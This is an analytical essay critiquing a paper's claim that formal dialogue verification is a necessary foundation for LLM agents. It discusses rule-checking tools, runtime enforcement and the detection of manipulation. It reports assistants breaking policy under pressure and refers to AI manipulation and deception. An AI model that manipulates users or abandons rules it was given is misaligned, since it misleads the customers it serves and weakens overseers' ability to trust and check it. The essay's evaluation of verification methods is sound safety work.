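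1. Agents that run on language models are erratic. They invent facts, contradict themselves and may stop following a rule that they followed earlier.
2. They have no explicit record of beliefs or commitments for a verifier to inspect.
3. Principles for trustworthy AI and laws such as the EU's AI Act require safe and predictable behaviour, but the principles do not say how to ensure it in free conversation.
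4. Formal dialogue models can turn these requirements into precise properties that a program can check.
5. Formal dialogue verification is therefore "a necessary foundation" for using such agents in the real world.

There is good evidence that assistants behave erratically, particularly under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93 per cent of ordinary tasks but only 24 per cent of those with hostile customers. But erratic behaviour is a different fault from manipulation. The retailer's assistant may omit the filter every time, and making it more consistent would only make it sell more reliably.

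Older kinds of verification are hard to apply because there is no record of beliefs. TRAC shows that rules about what the assistant says, and in what order, can be checked against the conversation instead. But the conversation isn't enough to check for manipulation as the same research group defined it in 2025, because that definition requires the speaker to have an intention.

The legal step supports requiring evidence, but not necessarily a mathematical proof. Nieves and colleagues themselves ask for "transparent, auditable evidence", some of which could also come from a large test on real customers or a published copy of the assistant's instructions. A regulator might reasonably want a proof for a rule about refunds and a statistical test for misleading advice.

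The fourth step is the weakest on manipulation. It relies partly on the 2025 workshop abstract, which reports no tests. The paper's procedure for checking a conversation gives a verdict but has no step for stopping or correcting a reply. The whole procedure also depends on turning real conversations into formal moves, which remains an open problem.

Even if all four steps held, they would show that formal verification is useful, not that it is necessary. Training and disclosure have each reduced deception or influence in experiments without a formal model of the dialogue. A defender of formal verification could fairly object that neither method offers a guarantee, and that a small chance of serious harm is unacceptable in medicine or finance. But formal verification of free text cannot offer an unconditional guarantee either, as long as it relies on a fallible labeler to translate the text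 into logic.

The paper concludes more modestly that formal dialogue verification is "a promising foundation". The argument is easier to defend for agents that can issue refunds or open private records, because their actions already have a precise form and Agent-C shows that a program can enforce rules on them with tolerable overhead. For an assistant that only talks, the argument depends on whether someone can build a labeler that recognizes misleading answers, a problem that statistical detectors also face.
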